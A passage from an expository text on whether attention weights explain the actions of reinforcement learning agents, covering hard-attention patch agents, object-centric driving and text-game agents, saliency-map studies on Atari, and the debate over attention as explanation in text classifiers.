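Tang and colleagues tested their agent on two games. In CarRacing, which is seen from above, the agent steers, accelerates and brakes on a randomly generated track. It earns 1,000 points in total for covering every tile of the track and loses 0.1 points per step. In DoomTakeCover, which is seen in the first person, it moves left or right to dodge fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives, up to 2,100. The usual threshold for solving each game is an average score over 100 episodes of 900 in CarRacing and 750 in DoomTakeCover.

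The agent averaged 914 on CarRacing and 1,125 on DoomTakeCover. The closest competitor on both, with 906 and 1,092, was a world-model agent, which learns to compress and predict video frames and bases its actions on the compressed version. The difference on DoomTakeCover means little, because both agents' scores had a standard deviation of more than 550 points across episodes. Still, the patch agent matched the world-model agent with less than a thousandth as many weights.

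They then altered the scenery without retraining the agents. They shifted the colours of the road and grass, put black bars down both sides of the screen, or added a red blob near the car. In DoomTakeCover they raised the walls, changed the floor or hung a text sign in the air. The comparison included the world-model agent, an agent with the same network trained by a genetic algorithm, and one trained with PPO, a popular gradient-based method.

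| Scene | Patch agent | World model | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Shifted colours | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Vertical bars | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 | 959 | – | – |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | – | – |
| Different floor | 1,120 | 218 | – | – |
| Text sign | 1,035 | 240 | – | – |

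(The world model's original scores differ from those above because Tang and colleagues reran the released code.)

The patch agent's resilience follows from its design. If the black bars don't change which ten patches get the most votes, the controller receives the same 20 numbers as before. The world model compresses the whole frame, including the bars, and passes the result to its controller. But Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these alterations suit attention-based agents and didn't change the objects that matter for the task. The blob also did little harm to the performance of the two agents trained end to end.

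The selected patches mostly made sense to a human viewer. In CarRacing they lay along the edge of the road, mainly on the left because the car always drives anticlockwise. They moved to a bend before the car began to turn. In DoomTakeCover they covered fireballs, monsters and, near a corner, the wall. Some also fell on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used these as fixed points for judging distances to the fireballs. They may instead have been filler, because the agent has to choose ten patches even when fewer are useful.

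### A driver that never attends to the road

The agent failed when it attended to the new scenery. Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, and the agent attended to it and crossed over to drive in it. They take this as a sign that the agent generalises by attending to the right things rather than by reasoning about them. When they replaced the grass with a video of a cat, the car stopped and the selected patches settled on the cat.

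*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, measures this weakness. The patch agent's average score fell from 901 to between −107 and −56 on four replacement backgrounds. A car that covers no tiles in 1,000 steps scores −100, so the agent was barely driving.

In these cases the agent drives badly and its patches are in the wrong place, so they help a viewer diagnose the failure. The next experiment is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with random noise, and the agent trained on grass scored −58. They then trained new agents from scratch on the noisy background. Every patch these agents selected lay on the noise, yet they got around the track, with average scores of 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty.

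Tang and colleagues think the agent's controller learned to steer away from the selected patches, though a viewer who saw only the patches would probably conclude that the agent was distracted and couldn't drive. In the blog post *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tang and Ha (2020) suggest that the agent estimated where the lane was from the number of patches on the left and right of the screen. The noise covers everything except the road, so patches scattered over the noise leave a gap where the road is. More patches outline the gap better, which would explain why the score rose with the number of patches. Nobody appears to have tested this account directly, for instance by moving the patches to one side and checking which way the car turns.

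If it is right, the agent used the position of the road without selecting any patch of it. Saulières writes that the technique lets us understand which patches the agent bases its decision on. That is true in the narrow sense that the controller received only those ten positions from the frame, but the positions can carry information about parts of the image that no selected patch covers.

The patches also don't show what the controller does with a point. It might follow a highlighted kerb and steer away from highlighted noise, but both patches look the same on the screen. It might even use a similar rule in both cases, such as staying a certain distance from the points, although attending to the kerb looks sensible and attending to the noise looks absurd. A viewer can't tell which of the ten positions mattered, or whether the controller was relying on positions it remembered from earlier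 frames.

### What discarding information guarantees

Mott and colleagues had to run an experiment to check whether the faint parts of their attention maps mattered. For the patch agent, the design partly settles this question. If two frames produce the same ten positions in the same order, and the LSTM is in the same state, the action probabilities must be the same, however different the rest of the image is.

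In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) identify two conditions for this kind of guarantee. The mask must be all-or-nothing, because a soft mask lets some information through from everywhere. It must also apply to the input, because deeper layers have already mixed information from across the image. A location that looks like "the ball" on a map of deep features may also contain information about the paddle. Mott and colleagues' agent meets neither condition, while the patch agent meets both, since it computes each key and query from the raw pixels of one patch.

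Aniraj and colleagues built an image classifier in two stages. The first selects regions from the full image, and the second receives only those regions. To test reliance on backgrounds, they compared accuracy on objects against a typical background with accuracy on objects pasted onto a random one. The difference was 2.4 percentage points for their classifier and 6.0 for an unmasked network of the same size.

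However, the guarantee covers only the part of the network that comes after the selection. The selector still processes the whole image, and its choices can carry information. For example, in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector to pick a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, and a predictor to name the digit from that pixel. The predictor was right 96% of the time. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector was identifying the digit and encoding it in the choice of pixel. They also proved that for noise-free classification with at least as many inputs as classes, the best strategy for such a pair never needs more than one selected input.

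There are over 10²⁰ ways to choose ten positions out of 529, so the choice could carry far more information. But the patch agent's selector is much more limited than the one in the digit experiment. It has no information about position, so identical patches in different places always get the same number of votes, and it can't choose an arbitrary spot to mean "turn left". The noise agent probably relies on a milder effect, in which the selector reliably picks one kind of surface and the controller infers where the other kind must be.

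Jethani and colleagues point out that a selection can also omit inputs that matter only because they determine which other inputs matter. In a patient with chest pain, a heart scan may best predict the risk of death if a blood test for heart injury is abnormal, and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can use the blood test to choose between the two and then leave it out of the selection. In the patch agent, all 529 patches contribute to the scores that determine which ten are selected, so an unselected patch can affect the choice without appearing in the picture.

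Remedies for classifiers try to stop the predictor from using the pattern of selections. Jethani and colleagues first train the predictor on random selections, so that it can't learn a private code. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) trains the selector and predictor together but blends each unselected input with a random value from that input's normal range, which makes it hard for the predictor to detect which inputs were hidden. Neither remedy fits the patch agent, because its controller receives only the pattern of selections. A version that also passed on the content of the patches could use either remedy, and Tang and colleagues note that their design allows such a version.

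*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* shows a trade-off between this guarantee and robustness. It adds a soft attention layer that turns the patches into a grid of 1,024 learned codes, from which hard attention picks the top ten. The new agent scored 801 on the normal track, about 100 points less than the original, but it scored 646, 503, 661 and 171 on the four replacement backgrounds where the original had failed. However, each code mixes information from all over the image, so the ten selected codes no longer correspond to ten places on the screen. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later modifies the added layer, but only to speed up training.

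### Regions instead of squares

A square patch may contain half a kerb and some grass, and one object may span several patches. Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, replaced the squares with proto-objects, which are connected regions of similar colour. Their agent first reduces the image to at most eight colours, using a small learned filter that can shift the boundaries between colours. It describes each region with 11 numbers for its colour, position, size and shape. A frame contains about 11 to 13 regions on average, compared with 529 patches. The regions vote as before, but the controller receives only the coordinates of the top region's centre.

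The region agent has 1,406 weights, 62% fewer than the patch agent. Pinto and Tavares retrained the patch agent with the same reduced training budget to compare the two. On CarRacing, the region agent scored 910 and the patch agent 889, and the region agent trained in 36.5 hours instead of 97. On DoomTakeCover, the region agent scored 931 and the patch agent 959, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger version that selected ten regions scored 1,193, significantly more than the patch agent.

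The agent's behaviour is easier to interpret when it selects only one region. In CarRacing, it learned to select the smaller area of grass, which usually lies on the side towards which the car must turn. This plausibly explains how the agent can steer using a single moving point. Again, the agent drives without selecting the road.

In DoomTakeCover, the one-region agent ignored the fireballs, which its colour reduction had already erased from the image. It selected the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the player's current position, so a player who keeps moving has usually moved away by the time the fireball arrives.

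Pinto and Tavares point out that the patch agent did no better, even though its patches covered fireballs and walls. They suggest that its controller might also rely mainly on rhythmic movement and ignore the fireball positions it receives. Similar scores are weak evidence for this, since different strategies can work equally well, and their own ten-region agent seemed to react more to fireballs. But hard attention can't rule it out, because the controller may ignore the position of a selected patch, even though it never receives the content of a discarded one. One test would be to give the patch agent's controller false fireball positions and check whether it still survives as long.

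## Attention over named objects: vehicles on a road and facts in a text game

The attention maps of Mott and colleagues and the ten patches of Tang and colleagues mark places on a screen, and a viewer has to work out what is in each place. If the agent's input is a list of objects, each attention weight belongs to a named item, such as "the car on the left". The weights are computed the same way, but over items on a list instead of locations on a grid.

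In a driving simulator, the list of vehicles can come from the program that moves them, which already tracks their positions. A real car needs an object detector, usually a separate network that finds and labels things in camera images. An agent that plays a text game can extract its list of facts from the text. A detector may miss a cyclist, a simulator's list may leave out indicator lights, and a fact extractor may misread a sentence. The attention weights can't reveal any of these errors, because they cover only what is on the list.

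Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, describe further drawbacks. Experts often have to decide in advance how many objects there can be, what kinds, and which properties to record. A list with too much detail gives the agent irrelevant patterns to exploit, while a list with too little may leave out something the task requires.

Their test on Pong shows that an agent given a correct list of objects can still rely on the wrong one. An agent that received a list of the objects' properties won 21–0. When they changed the opponent so that it stood still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, which should make the game no harder, the same agent lost 21–0. An agent trained on ordinary pixels also did badly, with an average score of −4.4, but one that saw the picture with everything except the objects blacked out still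 scored 20. The likely reason for the failures is that the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can play well by tracking the paddle. The agent with the list had no attention mechanism, but if it had had one, a heavy weight on "opponent's paddle" might have exposed the shortcut.

### Relations between parts of an image

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) describes an early agent that works without a list of objects. It treats every cell of a grid over the image as a possible object, and each cell sends a query to all the others. The paper tests it on Box-World, a puzzle in which the agent must open a chain of locked boxes with coloured keys. Every key and lock is a single pixel, so a cell corresponds roughly to an object.

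In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. Keys and locks have matching colours, so the head might have been comparing colours. Zambaldi and colleagues therefore replaced the colours with arbitrary codes and found the same pattern. The agent also solved 97% of levels that required a key and lock it had never needed to combine in training, compared with 13% for an agent without attention. These weights are readable because the objects are so small. In an ordinary image, a car covers many cells, so no single cell represents it.

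### A driving agent with a single query

In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) trained an agent to cross a simulated four-way intersection with up to 14 other vehicles nearby. The simulator describes each vehicle with seven numbers: a flag for whether it is present, and two numbers each for position, velocity and heading. The agent can speed up, slow down or do neither, while a separate program steers. It earns 1 point for each step at full speed and loses 5 for a collision.

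A small network, the same for every vehicle, first turns the seven numbers into an encoding of 64. The agent's own car then produces a query $q_0$, and every vehicle, including the agent's own, produces a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The read-out is

$$\sum_i w_i v_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad w = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_0 \cdot k_0}{\sqrt{32}}, \frac{q_0 \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{32}}, \dots\right)$$

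where 32 is the length of a key. The agent has two such heads. It combines their read-outs, adds the result to its own car's encoding, and passes the sum through the output layers, which estimate the Q-value of each action.

In a made-up example with three vehicles and one head, each value vector is a single number:

| Vehicle | Match score | $e$ to the power of the score | Weight | Value vector |
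|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own car | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Car from the left | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | 4 |
| Car from the right | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1 |

The read-out is about 3.4. If the encoding of the agent's own car is 1, the output layers receive 4.4. Suppose they give "slower" a Q-value of 2, "no change" a Q-value of 1, and "faster" a Q-value of 5 minus their input, or 0.6. The agent then brakes for the car on the left. But if training had produced output layers that calculate the Q-value of "faster" as the input minus 1, that value would be 3.4, and the agent would accelerate into the intersection with the same attention weights.

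Because the agent sums over vehicles, it can handle any number of them, and the order in which the simulator lists them makes no difference. It also needs no added position code, because each vehicle's seven numbers already include its position.

Leurent and Mercat compared this agent with two others of about the same size, over 120 training runs each. One, an ordinary network that received a fixed-length list of vehicles, learned to drive fast and crashed often. The other received a grid map of the area and learned to wait until the intersection was completely clear. The attention agent learned to use gaps in the traffic and earned the most reward.

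Attention over objects doesn't always help an agent learn. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attention-based policy for Pong took about as long as a plain network to learn to return the ball, but longer to learn to score.

Leurent and Mercat displayed the weights as lines from the agent's car to the other vehicles, with thicker lines for larger weights. One attention head covered traffic from the left, and the other covered the front and right. The line to a vehicle thickened as the vehicle approached. In one scene, the agent had stopped for a car that looked as if it might cross its path. As soon as the car began to turn away, the attention weight on it dropped and the agent set off.

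When no other vehicle posed a threat, an attention head put its weight on the agent's own car, which can therefore serve as a "none of these" entry. The attention maps over images had no such entry.

These observations come from pictures of selected scenes, not from a measurement of how often the patterns hold. A line identifies a vehicle but not which of its seven numbers mattered, and finding that out requires analyzing the trained weights. The response to a vehicle also depends on the traffic rules used in training. From the same starting position, an agent trained on a priority road drove more aggressively than one trained to expect others to have priority.

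An agent can also attend to different objects when estimating future reward than when choosing actions. In the robot navigation tasks of *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the network that estimated future reward attended only to the target that yielded reward, while the network that chose actions also attended to some other objects. Explaining an action therefore requires the attention weights of the network that chose it.

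### How the reward changes what a driving agent attends to

Named categories let researchers compare attention across agents. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) examines three driving agents with the same architecture, training data and random starting point, but different rewards. The "basic" reward only penalises collisions, driving off the road and running red lights. The "minimal" reward adds an incentive for progress along a planned route. The "complete" reward also covers comfort and speeding, and includes a penalty that grows as the time to a possible collision falls below 1.5 seconds. All three agents drive about equally well by the benchmark's measure, with accuracies between 96.7% and 97.4%.

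At every step, each agent receives 280 items, called tokens, that describe its own car, the eight nearest road users, points on the road, traffic lights and the planned route. Sixteen learned queries attend to the tokens. Benabdelouahad and colleagues ran the agents on scenes of up to eight seconds from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, then averaged the attention weights and added them up by category.

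| Category | Tokens | Basic | Minimal | Complete | Complete, corrected for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 10 | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% | 4.6 |
| Road points | 200 | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% | 0.73 |
| Other road users | 40 | – | 4.2% | 5.6% | 0.39 |

The agent with only the route incentive added attended to the route twice as much as the agent with the complete reward, and nearly five times as much as the basic agent, which was not rewarded for following a route. However, the basic agent's figures come from three scenes, two of which ended early in crashes, while the other two agents drove through 50.

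The last column adjusts for the unequal number of tokens in each category. Road points make up 71% of the tokens, so they would get 71% of the attention if the agent spread it evenly. Benabdelouahad and colleagues divide each category's share of attention by its share of tokens, so a value of 1 means proportionate attention. Road points get over half of the total attention but less than their proportionate share, while the route gets 4.6 times its share.

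The same division gives only 0.39 for other road users. Averaged over all scenes, a road token therefore received nearly twice as much attention as a token for another road user. This fits poorly with the claim that the agent selectively monitors threats. Benabdelouahad and colleagues support that claim with one scene, in which each token for another road user received five to eight times as much attention as a road token during dangerous moments. Quiet scenes may have fewer than eight other road users, which would leave some of those 40 tokens empty and lower the average.

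Attention to other road users tended to rise with the risk of collision. For the complete-reward agent, the correlation within a scene averaged 0.29 across the 31 scenes where risk varied enough to measure it. Pooling all the time steps gave a correlation of only 0.09, because scenes also differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. In the 16 scenes with the strongest correlation, the share of attention on other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk.

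Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report a "vigilance prior", meaning that the complete-reward agent attends more to other road users even when there is no danger. It did so in 16 of the 26 scenes with enough calm driving to compare, by an average of 151%. That average excludes the other ten scenes, where the difference was absent or reversed. The researchers attribute the effect to the penalty for near-collisions, but the complete reward also added terms for comfort and speeding, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three. With only one network per reward, it also can't show how much attention would vary between training runs with the same reward.

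They suggest that developers could use attention to check whether a reward has taught an agent to monitor the right things. But they claim only that rewards shape the distribution of attention, and caution that the weights "may not faithfully reflect the causal chain from input to output". The weights come from the first attention layer, and four more layers then mix the information, so an agent could attend more to the route without relying on it more when braking.

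### Explanations from a graph of facts

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) applied attention to facts in text adventure games, where the player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "take egg". Its agent, HEX-RL, turns its attention weights into English sentences.

At each step, the agent uses a language model to answer several questions about the current text, such as "What am I carrying?" The model has been trained to answer questions about text games. The agent turns the answers into three-part facts, such as (egg, is, interactable), and adds them to a knowledge graph, a network of facts that grows as the agent explores. It sorts the facts into four subgraphs, which cover the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as location.

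The agent first combines the whole graph with the game's text into a summary $q_t$. It then compares $q_t$ with the contents of each subgraph to compute attention weights $\alpha_i$, and adds the weighted subgraphs to the summary:

$$v_t = q_t + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i \odot g'_i$$

Here $g'_i$ is the encoding of subgraph $i$, and $\odot$ applies the weights to it. The policy and the value function both use the result, $v_t$. To explain an action, the agent takes the facts with the largest weights and puts them into fixed sentence templates.

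Because $q_t$ already contains information from the whole graph and the text, a fact can affect the action through the first term in the equation even if its attention weight in the second term is close to zero. The attention weights over subgraphs therefore may not show every fact that influenced the action.

When the agent picked up a jewelled egg in the game *Zork*, the explanation was "egg is interactable". When it used a key in another game, the explanation was "I have key. Key is interactable." These facts make the actions possible, but they don't explain why the agent took the egg. Movements were harder to explain. For "go west" in a library's rare books room, the agent produced only "I am in the Rare Books now." Peng and colleagues attribute most failures to errors in extracting facts or to reasons that don't correspond to any type of fact in the graph.

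The readable graph reduced performance only slightly. Across nine games, HEX-RL earned an average of 28.2% of the available points, compared with 30.8% for the best comparable agent and 22.6% for one that used only the text.

Peng and colleagues then asked people to judge the explanations. They recruited 40 participants online, most of them unfamiliar with the games, and prepared 60 pairs of explanations from three games. Both explanations in a pair were for the same action. One came from the attention over facts, and the other quoted the part of the game's text with the most attention. Each participant read ten pairs and chose which explanation made them more confident that the action was right, which seemed more like human thinking, and which better helped them understand the agent's choice. At least five people judged each pair.

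The majority preferred the facts on all three questions, and the differences were statistically significant, but agreement between participants was only fair. Those who preferred the quotations found them intuitive but often incoherent, and thought the facts sounded robotic. Answers to the three questions were strongly correlated (0.67 to 0.89), so participants may have been expressing one general impression rather than three separate judgements.

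HEX-RL also produces longer, post hoc explanations that link an action to a later goal, such as climbing a tree to take the egg. After training, Peng and colleagues recorded 300 runs of a game and looked for steps that regularly preceded later ones. They filtered the candidates with a language model trained on human play, then kept steps that shared an object or place, or that mattered for the score. In a second study, participants rated both kinds of explanation from 1 to 5 on five statements. The longer explanations scored significantly higher for making the sequence of actions understandable in light of the goal, and about the same on the other four statements. The method worked poorly when many routes led to the same place, because no single earlier step was essential.

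Both studies measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether the cited facts influenced the agent. A participant who reads "egg is interactable" can judge whether it is a sensible reason to take the egg, but can't tell whether the agent would have taken it without that fact. Explanations also don't necessarily help people act. Fernandes and Sardinha gave people real-time explanations from an intrinsically explainable AI teammate and found no statistically significant improvement in performance.

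## Whether an attention map explains an action

With attention maps over images, as with HEX-RL's explanations, it is unclear whether the highlighted information affected the action. Suppose a Space Invaders agent's attention map has a bright spot to the left of the ship. A bullet reaches the spot, and the ship moves right. A viewer could draw conclusions of very different strength from this.

The most modest conclusion to draw from an attention map is that information from a highlighted place reached the part of the network that chooses actions. In an agent with an attention bottleneck, the attention weights and value vectors are largely enough to determine whether it did.

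A claim about influence is stronger, because it means the agent would have acted differently if the information had been different. Testing it requires changing what is at that place, or the attention weight on it, and running the agent again. Mott and colleagues did this in their threshold test for the faint parts of their maps, but not for the bright ones.

The viewer usually goes further and infers that the agent moved because a bullet was about to hit it. Other rules would produce the same scene. The agent might dodge anything that enters that column, harmless or not, or it might move to the right at a fixed point in the enemies' firing pattern. Telling these rules apart takes several experiments that each change one thing, such as putting a harmless object in the bullet's place or firing a bullet at an unusual moment. If the inferred reason is correct, it should predict what the agent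 does in each experiment.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Researchers rarely run such experiments. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited the main methods for making saliency maps. Eleven of those papers used maps to make claims about how an agent behaves, and all 46 claims were about Atari games. The review counted attention maps as one of four kinds of saliency map. The others were Jacobian maps, which show how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, perturbation maps, which come from blurring small regions, and object maps, which come from masking whole objects.

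| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| All four kinds | 46 | 40 | 3 |

The nine claims based on attention maps come from Mott and colleagues and from Nikulin and colleagues. The claims include ones about trip-wires in Space Invaders, the scanning of paths in Ms. Pac-Man and tunnels in Breakout. Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into Seaquest, but that experiment is irrelevant to the claims about trip-wires and tunnels.

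Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside it. The agent went past without eating it. When they inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They ran it several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

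Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. According to one, a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious observation could show this to be false, because nobody has specified what "misunderstanding" would consist of. They recommend putting every claim into a template:

> {concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

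For the trip-wire claim, X would be the areas on either side of the ship, R would be a way of detecting bullets that enter them, and B would be a move in the opposite direction. Each part of the claim could be wrong on its own. For example, the agent might respond to something other than bullets, or make the same move when no bullet comes.

They test such claims by changing the state of the game rather than the picture. They use ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object and then draws the new scene. Blurring part of a frame produces an image the game could never show, so the network's output for it may mean little.

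The change also has to leave the concept in question intact. Sliding all the bricks in Breakout sideways moves a tunnel without destroying it. Teleporting the player across a maze is much less useful, because it changes the distance to every enemy and every escape route at once. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention.

### Three tests on Breakout and Amidar

The agents in these tests were ordinary convolutional networks with no attention mechanism and no memory. On Breakout, the saliency map was bright around a gap in the bricks, which seems to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this interpretation by sliding the bricks sideways to move the tunnel. If the brightness reflected a general concept of a tunnel, it should have followed the tunnel, but it faded when the tunnel moved left and increased when the tunnel moved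 right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not reappear.

The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was. However, the researchers measured only the map and did not check whether the agent sent the ball through the relocated tunnel. The agent may have learned to aim at tunnels in the places where it usually made them.

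The next test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, or replaced it with a random number at similar intervals. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

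All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, and the resets and random numbers did the most harm. But the brightness of the score display on the map changed over time almost as it did in the normal game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness on object maps was only 0.04 to 0.27. So the map correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

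Also in Amidar, enemies appeared to brighten on the maps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent monitored nearby threats. But over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the effect on brightness was close to zero.

In the perturbation maps of the recorded game, all five enemies tended to be slightly brighter when they were closer, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers set the distances themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so bringing an enemy closer didn't reliably make it brighter.

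Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. Their experiments covered Jacobian, perturbation and object maps but not built-in attention maps, so the only evidence against attention maps is that nobody had tested the claims drawn from them. They also expect repeated changes to work poorly on agents with memory, which include Mott and colleagues' agent.

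### Tracking attention during training

Some later studies pair maps with behavioural tests from the start. Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute an "attention profile", which gives each object's share of the agent's attention. Their agents have no attention mechanism, so the profile is a post hoc explanation. The method divides the network's output among the units of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. The researchers add up the amounts assigned to each object's pixels and average over 50 frames.

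Researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning methods: DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO. Early in training, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents put about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents.

When Selder and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the others were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any agent. QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so this weakness couldn't be seen from its score. The profile identified an object that influenced the agents, but it didn't show what they used the bricks for.

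Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf used an earlier version of the method in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024). They added a second ball to Pong, which in one variant was worth nothing. They then sent both balls towards the trained agent at once, too far apart for it to hit both, on 100 different trajectories. The agents' preferences matched their attention. Agents trained with the worthless ball still attended to it somewhat and sometimes went for it. Selder and colleagues repeated the test with the balls' colours swapped, and the preferences stayed the same.

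Their third case is less convincing. An agent had to press one of four buttons with a simulated arm, and it relied heavily on readings from the arm's joints. The researchers suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons did attend to the buttons more, but they scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for the original agents. They had barely learned the task, so their extra attention to the buttons is weak evidence of what a successful agent would need.

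### The dispute over text classifiers

Language researchers have examined built-in attention more directly. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested networks that read a text and answer a question about it, such as whether a film review is positive. A recurrent layer reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. The attention mechanism takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and an output layer turns the sum into a prediction. People often highlight the heavily weighted words as the reason for the prediction.

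Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They ranked words by attention weight, by how sensitive the output was to each word, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, attention's average agreement across tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 with sensitivity and from 0.08 to 0.49 with deletion.

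They also argued that different weights should produce different predictions. When they shuffled the weights among the words at random, the prediction often hardly changed, even where one word had held most of the weight. Then they used an optimiser to find the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". The alternative weights highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, so the researchers saw no reason to say that "waste" was responsible for it.

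Changing the attention weights did sometimes change the prediction, for example when the network correctly identified diabetes from a hospital record. A single word such as "diabetic" was probably decisive in those cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but rejected the argument from alternative weights. In the original network, the layers that compute the attention weights are trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace bypassed those layers and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights. An average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. An explanation can also be useful without being the only possible one.

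They proposed tests that keep the network intact. The simplest is to force all the weights to be equal and retrain. On a task of sorting news articles, this lowered the score from 0.964 to only 0.960, so attention was doing almost nothing there, and the maps for that task can't settle the dispute either way. For diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. (These are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

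A harder test trains a whole second network, the adversary, to give the same predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the predictions of the adversary and the original, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights. TVD measures the distance between the predictions, KL measures how far apart the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in weights counts.

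On IMDb film reviews, the adversary scored 0.905 and the original 0.902, but their attention weights differed by 0.615 on a measure whose maximum is about 0.69. Networks that predict equally well can therefore attend very differently, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found such networks harder to produce than the separate searches for each text had suggested.

They then gave the weights to a much simpler model, which processes each word with no information about its neighbours, to check whether the weights meant anything outside the network that produced them.

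| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself, so they did mark informative words. The adversary's weights were much worse on every task except anaemia, probably because its recurrent layer had carried the useful information over to other words and its attention had shifted to them.

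Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what kind of explanation people want. A plausible explanation convinces a person, and a faithful one reflects how the network reached its output. They think attention can often provide a plausible explanation, but the adversaries are a reason not to treat a map as the one true account of a prediction.

Researchers later looked for better ways to use the weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and counted how soon the decision flipped. Multiplying each weight by the output's sensitivity to it gave a better ranking than the weight alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions another correction, which accounts for the size of the vectors that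 the weights multiply, a factor that mattered for location D in the four-location example.

### What carries over to agents

This criticism can also apply to an agent that sees the image only through attention. The text classifiers had the same kind of bottleneck. Their output layer received only the weighted sum, yet alternative weights still gave the same predictions. A bottleneck supports claims about what information the agent received, but not, by itself, claims about which information influenced its action or why.

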